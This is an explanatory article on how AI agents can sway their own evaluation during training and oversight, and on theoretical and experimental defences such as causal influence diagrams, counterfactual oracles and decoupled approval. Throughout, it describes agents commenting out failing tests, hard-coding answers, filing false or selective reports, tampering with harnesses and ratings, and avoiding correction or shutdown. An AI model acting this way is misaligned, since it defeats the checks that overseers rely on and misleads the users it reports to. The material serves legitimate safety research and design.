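# How to keep the episode being scored from influencing its own evaluation in AI training and oversight

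## How an episode can affect its own score

In training, scores determine which behaviour a model will repeat. After training, developers use scores to judge how well the model works and whether it has broken any rules. The person or program giving the score rarely sees everything the model did, and much of the evidence comes from the model itself, such as its answer, its explanation of the answer, logs and files. A model can therefore raise its score either by doing better work or by changing what the evaluator sees or believes. Many training and oversight designs try to make better work the only way to raise the score, mostly by giving the evaluator information that the model did not influence.

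Suppose the owner of a small invoicing program asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs, to fix a bug that puts the wrong due date on invoices issued on 29 February. The agent reads the code, changes a function, runs some tests and writes a short report. The owner reads the report, rates the job from one to five stars, and returns the next day with another bug.

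### Episodes and evaluators

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first input to the last output or action. Episodes in ordinary chatbot training are short. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts one prompt and one completion as a whole episode. Agent episodes are longer. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied how to grade agents on investment-banking tasks that took between 3 and 52 tool calls per episode. The trajectory is the ordered record of an episode's observations, reasoning, actions and results. The policy is the model that produced the trajectory, seen as a rule for choosing what to output or do next.

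An evaluator is whatever turns an episode into a score or verdict. It may be a rater, a person who scores or compares outputs, like the owner with the five stars. It may be a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output or trajectory. Some judge models have tools of their own and can run the code or open the files before giving a verdict; these are agentic judges. A verifier is a program, typically a test suite, that checks the result and returns a reward. (Dücker and colleagues use "verifier" more broadly, for judge models too.)

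A monitor reads an agent's activity to flag misconduct, not to grade the work. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) prompts a judge model to assess whether a response games the evaluation, and reserves a score of 10 for a response that makes no genuine attempt at the task. If the coding agent makes an honest attempt but gets the due date wrong, the test suite should fail it and the monitor should not flag it.

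### From a score to a training update

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards outputs that people prefer. Lambert describes the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022:

1. Developers train a base model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text.
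2. Raters compare answers to the same prompt (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts). Developers then fit a reward model to those choices. It takes in any answer and returns one number, an estimate of how well raters would like it.
3. The policy answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

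The third step trains the policy π to maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized.

Training with an AI judge uses the same arithmetic but replaces the raters with a model. The judge compares answers or grades each one directly, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for that prompt. Much of a rubric's appeal is that people can read and correct it. However, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a rubric is still a stand-in for quality and can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to it.

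Training with a verifier uses no preference model. A program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution, or runs the tests, and the reward is often 1 or 0. According to Lambert, such training can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. Many recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty, partly because developers find these rewards harder to exploit. That reason applies better to mathematical answers than to a test suite the agent can edit.

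The training update uses only the score, whichever evaluator supplies it. If a false sentence in the agent's report raised the rating from four stars to five, training makes such sentences more likely, just as it would have reinforced a correct fix. This can happen even if the agent did not intend to deceive. Similarly, when considering how cheating affects an evaluation's validity, the US standards agency NIST looks at whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or meant.

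### The work and the four other routes

An evaluator that learned nothing about the episode could not be fooled, but it would be useless because it would give good and bad fixes the same score. The agent's actions have to affect the score through the repaired program. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a training method that rewards the agent only for effects that do not pass through "delicate" parts of the world, such as a user's preferences or the physical implementation of the reward. The agent then has no incentive to manipulate the user, though it may still change the user's preferences by accident.

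An episode can affect its own score in four ways other than through the quality of the work. One is through what the model says about its work. The coding agent reports that due dates are now right in every leap year, when it has tried only 2024, and an owner who does not read code has little else to go on. In practice, models' accounts of themselves are poor evidence. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their attempts to cheat in its cyber tests, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time, as reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The extreme case is a model whose own grade is its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that inflating the grade then always earns at least as much reward as an honest attempt. Its experiments, on two small models and three tasks, found inflation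 only where the grade set the reward. The owner still needs a report, and a true and clear one is part of a good job, but reports become a problem when a false one scores as well as a true one.

An agent can also mislead by reporting only some of its results, even if everything it reports is true. Suppose it runs forty tests and two fail, but it shows the owner only the output for the date module, where every test passed. The owner then draws a reasonable conclusion from an unrepresentative sample. Giving the evaluator the full trajectory helps because it includes the two failures, but it contains results only for the commands the agent chose to run. If the agent never tested 29 February 2028, reading the trajectory won't show the evaluator how the code handles that date.

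An episode can also affect its own score by changing files, logs or other state that the evaluator will read later. For example, a coding agent might comment out the line in a test file that checks the February due date. Every remaining test then passes, and the verifier gives full marks to a broken program. This is a false positive, a failed episode that the evaluator marks as a success. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found that agents had succeeded by commenting out such checks in at least 0.2% of the logs for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In at least 4.8% of the logs for an internal security benchmark, agents had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

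The remaining route is through lasting changes to the evaluator's beliefs, preferences or future training data. After a week of confident reports, the owner stops opening the program before giving her star rating. Perhaps she has also come to like reports that mention no doubts. These changes affect how she judges later fixes, whereas a single false report misleads her only about the fix it describes. Her ratings also help train the next reward model, so her new habits will affect other users. Automated evaluators are vulnerable to similar changes. Some agents rewrite their own harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that later versions of such agents inherit an altered component, so one act of tampering can distort many later rounds.

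Tampering means raising the score by changing the feedback process or its inputs instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is the wider term for any way of getting a high score without fulfilling the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts padded or flattering answers as reward hacking, along with rewritten tests. The wider term matters because some hacks use none of the four routes. For example, without lying or changing any tests, the coding agent could write a function that returns the correct due date for the dates in the test file and nonsense for all others. The score would come from the work itself, because the test is too narrow to expose the fault.

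### Information from outside the episode

In-episode content is anything the evaluator reads that the model wrote, selected or altered during the episode. Outside information is evidence that it neither wrote nor selected. What matters is who could touch the evidence, and the same test suite can fall on either side. Left in a folder the agent can write to, it is in-episode content; restored from a clean copy before grading, it is outside information. The main kinds are these:

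- Feedback given before the action. The owner approves or rejects a proposed change before the agent applies it, so the change cannot affect her verdict. She does have to foresee what it will do, and the agent still wrote the proposal.
- Hidden tests. A developer keeps back some checks, say a set of leap years the agent never sees, which would catch the function with the hard-coded dates. *Countdown-Code* (2026) withholds a true reward from training altogether and uses it only to see when the training reward has come apart from it.
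- Reference answers, such as a due date worked out by an accountant or the repair that human programmers eventually made. These fail if the agent can find them. Hamin and Edelman caught agents looking up newer versions of the code they were supposed to mend.
- The evaluator's own inspection of the result. The owner, or an agentic judge, creates an invoice dated 29 February and looks at it.
- Outcomes observed later: whether customers complain in March, or whether another programmer has to undo the change. Such evidence is slow, and by then other causes have had time to act.
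- Records kept by the infrastructure, such as the log of a test server that the agent cannot write to. In one of its evaluations, AISI discovered an incident because its network security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor.

A judge that inspects the agent's workspace may find things the agent left there, so inspection takes some engineering. Dücker and colleagues start their agentic judge, Gandalf, only after the episode has ended. It runs under a separate user account on a temporary copy of the files, with tools that cannot modify the agent's work. On 2,464 criteria from the banking tasks, Gandalf's verdicts differed from those of human bankers 9.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for a judge that read only the trajectory. The gap was wider for checks of accounting conventions (10.9% against 16.2%) and almost absent for visual presentation. On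 personal-assistant tasks, where a criterion may depend on whether a message was actually sent, Gandalf erred on 5.3% of criteria, the trajectory-only judge on 7.6%, and a grader working from a snapshot of the files on 21.8%.

These are ordinary mistakes. The study did not train agents against the judges, so it doesn't show how well the designs hold up once a policy has had thousands of chances to find their weak points. Gandalf's prompt still includes the agent's final message, so the judge reads the agent's claims about its work along with the evidence the judge gathers itself. Measuring how much such claims sway a judge requires controlled tests.

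### Why training turns a small error into a target

An evaluator can be wrong without doing harm. If the owner gives everybody one star too many, the best job still gets the most stars. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the importance of an error depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimization favours.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a model can produce three outputs for a prompt. The score combines true acceptability (weight 0.6) with an irrelevant feature (weight 0.4), and the third output, which is rare, does very well on that feature.

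| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This score correctly ranks two different outputs from the untrained model about 92% of the time, but it gives the worst output, C, the highest score. Suppose a simple optimizer draws several outputs and keeps the one that scores best. The expected acceptability of the output it keeps is 0.74 with one draw and 0.84 with four, since A usually beats B. It drops back to 0.76 with sixteen draws and to 0.47 with a hundred, because a batch that large nearly always contains C.

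This rise and fall is called over-optimization. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023 using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward rose with the square root of the policy's KL distance from its starting point and then declined. Over-optimization can still occur with rubrics. In one medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the separate gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 while the score being optimized kept climbing to 72%, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240.

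The curve does not hold in every case. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some scoring errors are harmless or even speed up learning, including some that rank outputs in the wrong order. The effect of an error also depends heavily on what the policy already does. If the coding agent comments out a failing check in one episode out of fifty, the test suite will reward it for that, and training will make the behavior more common. Training can't reinforce the behavior if the agent never does it. *Countdown-Code* found that most off-the-shelf models had no strong tendency to hack and could still benefit from training on a flawed reward. Fine-tuning on data that contained hacks could create that tendency, though one model, Llama3.1-8B, still hacked at a rate close to zero.

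## What theory says about feedback an agent cannot steer

Before training starts, a designer wants to know which ways of raising the score a setup leaves open. Theorists treat this as a question about incentives. They imagine an agent that always finds the policy with the highest expected reward, write down everything that reward depends on, and ask whether interfering with the feedback would ever increase the reward. A capable enough agent may get around any barrier between it and its reward, so this approach relies on the agent having no reason to try, because getting past the barrier would not increase its reward.

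### Reading incentives off a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse an agent's incentives to steer its feedback. These diagrams link the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it makes that decision. The agent can have a reason to influence some quantity X for the sake of reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through X, to a reward. If every chain from X to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, its only reason to influence X is to make X more informative for those decisions.

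Their running example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds about. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each time step the agent observes the reward

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The user intends the reward parameters θ_diamond and θ_rock to be +1 and −1, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both parameters. Each parameter also has its own square, and the parameter flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps there. An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects all the diamonds and rocks. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it then observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward function would give −1.

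In the diagram, the first action A₁ affects both the next state S₂, which includes the positions of the rocks and diamonds, and the next reward parameters Θ₂. The reward R₂ depends on both. The user wants the agent to earn reward through A₁ → S₂ → R₂, but the chain A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ gives it a reason to change its reward function. Cutting the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ would require completely preventing the agent from influencing the parameters, so the remedies instead replace the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ by making the reward depend on something else.

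A chain of arrows shows only that tampering may increase the agent's reward. If the starting function already gave every state the maximum reward, for example, the agent would gain nothing by altering it. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), tampering is certain to increase reward if one action changes the reward to a value above every genuine reward. The optimal policy then takes that action whenever it can.

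### Optimizing the current reward function

One remedy is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that rewrite their own code. A standard agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), which scores each future state with the reward parameters in place when that state arrives. At time k, the modified agent instead simulates the states each plan would lead to and maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). Its actions cannot change Θ_k, which was set before it acted, so changing the parameters later would add nothing to this sum.

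However, the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function it has at that time. An agent that collects rocks today may push them out again after its reward function is corrected. If it plans for this, it has a reason to protect its current reward function, through the chain A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. In the gridworld, such an agent leaves the parameter squares alone, but it gathers rocks and walks around the user to avoid correction.

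The alternative is an agent that plans as if it would always follow its current reward function. No causal chain then leads from Θ₂ to the reward it is maximizing, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek her out. In this gridworld, she is on its way, so it passes her, receives the corrected reward function and gathers diamonds. It succeeds partly because of the layout, since it would not cross the board to find her.

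Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the best possible follow-up, may naturally ignore future changes to the reward function. Some variants of SARSA, which values an action by the follow-ups the agent actually takes, may account for them.

The proofs require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect it, the agent may gain by rewriting it to convince them that it will cooperate. Rewards must also depend only on the state of the world. If the function also assigned value to the reward functions that might replace it, the agent would again have a motive to influence it. For an agent that plans around later changes to its reward function, the proofs also require that the function give no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function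 to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

Shortening an agent's planning horizon also limits what it has reason to control. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that optimizes each step only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of that step. An ordinary agent can have a reason to control every later state and reward, but the paper proves that a MONA agent can have a reason to control only the current step's state and rewards. Those rewards include the overseer's approval, so the theorem does not rule out an agent misleading the overseer to win approval for a single step.

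Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, addresses agents that avoid correction. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 if it walks straight to a target and refuses any shutdown request on the way, 9 if it first detours to press a button that blocks such requests, and 6 if it walks straight there and obeys them. Banning refusals makes the detour the best plan. Rewarding the agent for shutting down may lead it to trigger requests on purpose. Hudson's method lets the agent refuse without penalty. When the agent chooses a route, the method gives it the reward it would expect from that route if it refused requests, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. Accepting requests now yields 10 + δ on the direct route and 9 + δ on the detour, so the agent walks straight to the target and obeys any request. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not include a preference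 about which goal the agent has. The method still requires that blocking updates lower the agent's expected reward, since the incentive does not strictly rule out blocking them when it doesn't.

### Learning what the user intended

An agent that judges by its current reward function does nothing to find out whether that function is right. Under direct learning, the reward depends on what the user actually intends, a fixed quantity Θ* that nobody observes directly. Ratings, corrections and instructions count only as evidence about Θ*. This evidence can affect rewards only through the agent's own later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The assumptions are the same as for the current-function agent, with the user's data in place of the reward function. In the gridworld, an agent that has grounds to trust the user goes to her at once, learns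 that she wants diamonds and collects them. It disregards corrections from a source it has grounds to distrust.

The difficulty is now in specifying the agent's model of the evidence. Because what the user wants, Θ*, is never observed, the agent cannot learn from data how feedback relates to it. The designer has to specify how probable each piece of feedback is, given Θ* and what the agent has just done.

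Suppose the owner of the invoicing program is equally likely to prefer confident reports or reports that list doubts. The agent pesters her into approving a confident report, which works 90% of the time whichever kind she prefers. An agent with a correct model of this would keep the odds even. An agent that assumes she approves freely might put the chance of approval at 90% if she prefers confident reports and 20% if she doesn't, and would then become 82% sure that she prefers them. The theory gives the agent no motive to mislead itself this way, but doesn't prevent it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a common model of users, in which people tend to choose whatever serves their goals, does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. A wrong model can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction. A motive to gather information can be unwelcome too, since it could lead an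 agent to interrogate the user by force.

With a counterfactual reward function, the designer doesn't have to specify that model. The designer picks a simple fixed policy, π_safe, and the agent maximizes the reward function that the user would have given it had it followed π_safe. The diagram then contains an actual and a hypothetical copy of the world, and no arrow runs from the agent's real actions into the hypothetical copy. In the gridworld, π_safe might have the agent go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how she makes corrections can predict that she would have set the function to reward diamonds, so it seeks diamonds.

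This works if the user's reactions follow stable rules that the agent can learn and that hold in both copies of the world. However, a real correction may not count. Suppose the owner spots a wrong tax rate only because the agent opened an old invoice. If she would never have spotted it under π_safe, the agent can disregard her instruction to fix it. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest an agent that learns in one of these ways but plans as if its learning process will never change. It then has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process with a fixed reward function.

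These remedies protect the function that computes the reward, but a correct function can still receive false inputs. Most of the tampering in the invoicing example affects what the evaluator sees. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts the pictures as diamonds. Human raters who see only part of an episode can be misled in a similar way.

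One answer is to base the reward on the agent's belief about where the diamonds are instead of on the image. An agent that predicts future observations benefits from accurate beliefs even when its lens is covered, because the real view may return. This approach requires the reward function to interpret those beliefs correctly and the observations to sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Another answer is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but the one in their proof rewards only following that policy, so a designer who already had the policy could program it directly instead.

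### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent that learns its reward function while acting on it may be able to steer the learning towards whichever function is easiest to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that limit this. It describes a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R, given a complete history h of actions and observations.

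A process is unriggable if the expected reward function, averaged over the histories a policy might produce, is the same for every policy. The agent can change how much it learns, but it cannot shift the average. A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

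P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where μ runs over the possible environments.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect honest evidence to move its beliefs in a direction it has chosen. The converse holds only in part. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues prove that some uninfluenceable process has the same expected reward functions, and so the same optimal behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. (Everitt and colleagues apply "uninfluenceable" to the weaker condition on expectations, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable.)

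In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer is final. Banking is the easier goal, with a reward of 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor function. Whether the child can rig the outcome depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child expects | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | The learning process is |
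|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. But if the mother is certain to say banker and the father is certain to say doctor, the child decides the career by choosing which parent to ask, and asks the mother because her answer leads to a reward of 10 instead of 1.

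With separate coin flips, the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in some worlds the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". Hearing "banker" from the mother makes banking certain, so banking must be right in every world where she would give that answer, including these. By the same reasoning, the father's answer means medicine must be right in these worlds too. Banking and medicine cannot both be right, so the reward function is not a fact about the world, and the process is influenceable.

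An agent that can rig its feedback can prefer an action that earns less under every possible reward function. Suppose the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either function. Asking her then earns 9 under the banker function and 0 under the doctor function, while asking the father earns 10 and 1. The child still asks the mother, because her answer selects the banker function, for a reward of 9, whereas the father's answer selects the doctor function, for a reward of 1.

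Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a gridworld version in which each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the two reward functions count equally if the agent has asked neither parent. When both parents would say doctor, the agent learned not to ask and went straight for the banker's money, for a nominal reward of 4.9 and a true reward of −0.1. An agent with a counterfactual learning process, which counted only what the mother would have said, went for the doctor's stethoscope and received 0.9. When separate coin flips determined the parents' answers, the ordinary agent asked the father because he stood nearer. If the mother's answer is correct, the ordinary agent's nominal reward was 5.2 but its true reward was 2.45, while the counterfactual agent received 5.0.

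An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the rewards because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

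Uninfluenceable learning is therefore the safer target, but Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers would have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the counterfactual approach with a reward written on a note in an envelope. An agent whose task is to maximize the reward written during the next hour can write the note itself. If its task is instead to maximize the reward somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on, forging the note does not help it.

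The same idea applies to oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, because an oracle's answer can change what it predicts. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, imagine a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction drives investors away, the company collapses, and the system gets a perfect score for accuracy.

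Rewarding accuracy more carefully does not solve this. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting its true beliefs, provided the report does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that when the report does affect the outcome, the best-scoring report is generally not honest. Even honest reports can differ greatly in their effects. In the paper's example, depositors read a forecast of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the actual probability of a run once published. Under the paper's quadratic rule, the 10% forecast, which calms depositors, and the 90% forecast, which makes a run likely, both have an expected score of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for the 60% forecast.

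Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. On a small random share of questions, an event E hides the answer from people. An automated checker waits for the real outcome and scores the answer, giving R. On all other questions the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

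R′ = I_E × R,

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. With a proper scoring rule, the oracle's best answer is its honest expectation of what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

Suppose an oracle can give either of two answers. A self-fulfilling answer would score 0.4 if nobody read it and 1.0 if people did. An accurate answer would score 0.9 if nobody read it and 0.7 if people did.

| How the oracle earns reward | Self-fulfilling answer | Accurate answer |
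|---|---|---|
| People read every answer, and every answer earns its score | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1% of answers hidden, every answer earns its score | 0.994 | 0.702 |
| 1% of answers hidden, only hidden ones earn their score (R′) | 0.004 | 0.009 |

Hiding 1% of answers has almost no effect if the oracle is also rewarded for answers that are read. The designer would then have to hide more than 37.5% of answers before the accurate answer earned the higher reward. If the oracle is rewarded only for hidden answers, the accurate answer earns more at any hiding rate above zero, because the rate multiplies both rewards equally. The rate does affect how fast the oracle learns. At 1%, a thousand questions yield about ten scored answers.

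Another drawback is that the predictions people read describe what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit came to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For example, a company due to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true for that company, and R′ does not reward the oracle for finding it.

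The safety argument also requires a checker that the oracle cannot manipulate, and someone has to find out the real outcome. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. The argument also requires that people not put a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first could foresee that they would read the second one's answer, and would then predict a world influenced by that answer.

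*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that competition can also reduce the incentive to steer, without hiding anything. Several predictors forecast the result of each action a person might take, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. Steering the person towards a more predictable action raises every predictor's accuracy score equally, so none gains by it. The basic theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Decoupled approval instead separates feedback from influence by asking for approval of a different action from the one the agent takes.

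### People whose preferences change anyway

Counterfactual designs need a baseline, a version of the user whom the agent has not influenced. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues object that people's preferences change with or without AI, so choosing whose preferences count is a value judgement. They model this with dynamic-reward Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which the agent's actions can change, and gives each θ its own reward function R_θ.

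In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, he rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once convinced, he rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gets 30 over three steps if it leaves him alone, but 100 if it shows him the theories at each step (−100 + 100 + 100).

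Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him here, as optimizing the current reward function would. But if he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one and pulls him back if he changes his mind. Using the preferences he would have developed without the system, much as a counterfactual reward function does, lets him change his mind, but the system can't help him do better than he would have on his own. This approach can also make someone miserable. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Without the system he would keep his ambition, so the system pushes him into poetry and holds him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

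They also describe an AI trainer that nudges Diana to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want the nudges, but once she is energized, she welcomes them and wants more. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would favor Bob's original preferences and Diana's later ones. A rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike.

Carroll and colleagues offer a partial reply, proposing that the system may influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule avoids favouring any one version of the person, but it permits only inaction in both Bob's and Diana's cases. They also defend the do-nothing baseline as a tool for analysis, and argue that designers have more reason to be cautious when people cannot say what doing nothing would mean.

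The objection has less force for many of the tasks that evaluators grade. A case is ambiguous in Carroll and colleagues' sense only if no single policy is best according to every version of the person. Every version of the invoicing program's owner wants the right due date, even if a week of confident reports changes which kind of report she prefers. Where the versions do disagree, an uninfluenceable process still keeps the agent from settling the disagreement in its own favour. People have to choose the baseline and may choose badly, but they can do so openly before the agent starts.

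### From incentives to trained networks

A proof of this kind shows that if an agent maximizes the stated objective and the world matches the diagram, the agent has no reason to influence a particular quantity. It may still influence that quantity by accident. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded only for acting randomly. It has no reason to change anyone's preferences, but its random actions may change them anyway.

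A proof also doesn't show that training will produce the agent in the diagram. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". A network deployed with fixed parameters receives no reward, but they treat it as a reward maximizer because that often predicts its behaviour well. This description leaves out the system's limited reasoning ability and inputs designed to confuse it.

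The fiction can also understate the danger. When a network learns to predict from historical records, its answers could not have affected the outcomes, so no chain of arrows in the causal diagram gives it a reason to steer events. Hudson describes several ways it might come to steer them anyway. It might learn to search over possible answers for the one with the best expected score. It might generalize from old data to a deployment in which its answers do affect outcomes. Developers or customers might also keep the models whose predictions come true, whatever the reason, and so select for steering that the training objective never rewarded. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues set aside the question of what goals a trained model ends up with. They say an important next step is to turn their principles into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

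## Experiments in simulated environments with corruptible feedback

Ordinary reinforcement learning simulators cannot show whether an agent will tamper with its reward, because nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that delivers it. In 2020, DeepMind researchers built a simulator without this protection and used it to test decoupled approval. In January 2025, another group at Google DeepMind published tests of the short-horizon method MONA on language models and in a gridworld.

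### Corrupt feedback decision processes

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines a corrupt feedback Markov decision process, which has the states, actions and true reward function of an ordinary decision process, but the agent never sees the true reward. In state s the agent takes an action a and submits a query k asking a supervisor for feedback. The supervisor answers δ(s, k), but the agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where s′ is the state its action led to and c is the corruption function. If the action disturbed nothing, c passes the answer on unchanged.

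Suppose the coding agent asks the owner of the invoicing program to rate a fix. The state s′ includes whatever she has read and believes by then, so a misleading report can change the rating the agent receives. The true reward function is used only to evaluate the agent afterwards. The agent's designer chooses what feedback the supervisor provides, such as rewards, demonstrations or ratings of possible actions.

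If c can be any function, it could turn every answer into a 7 and leave the agent nothing to learn from. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) recounts a 2017 proof by Everitt and colleagues that no agent can do well in general when the reward it sees may differ from the true one. Their solution was richer data about the reward channel. Any method meant to withstand tampering therefore has to assume something about what tampering can do to the feedback.

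### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds on approval-directed agents, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. The rating already covers the action's long-term consequences, so training can treat each step separately without adding up later rewards. But if the overseer rates an action after the agent has taken it, the action may have changed the rating. Rating every proposed action beforehand would prevent this, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

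Decoupled approval gives similar protection without the wait. In each state the policy draws an action a, which the agent carries out. It also draws a query k, independently and with the same probabilities, and the overseer rates only k. The parameters θ of the policy then change by the rule

θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s),

where α is the learning rate and d̃ is the rating as it reaches the agent. The gradient term points in the direction that makes k more probable, so a high rating makes the agent more likely to choose k in future. The action a appears nowhere in the rule. Setting k equal to a would turn it back into ordinary policy-gradient learning.

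Now suppose tampering adds some amount c to the rating, and that c depends on what the agent did but not on which query the overseer rates. Because the policy draws a and k independently, the corruption contributes E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] to the expected update. The second factor is always zero:

Σ_k π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

Raising every rating by the same amount pushes up the probability of every option, but the probabilities must sum to 1, so these pushes cancel on average. The expected update is therefore the same as with honest feedback, although individual updates are noisier.

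The numbers in a two-action example from Uesato and colleagues also fit the invoicing program. The agent can either fix the due date, which is worth 1, or edit the rating form, which is worth 0 but makes every rating arrive 10 points too high.

| What the agent does | Rating that arrives for the fix | Rating that arrives for editing the form |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the due date | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the form | 11 | 10 |

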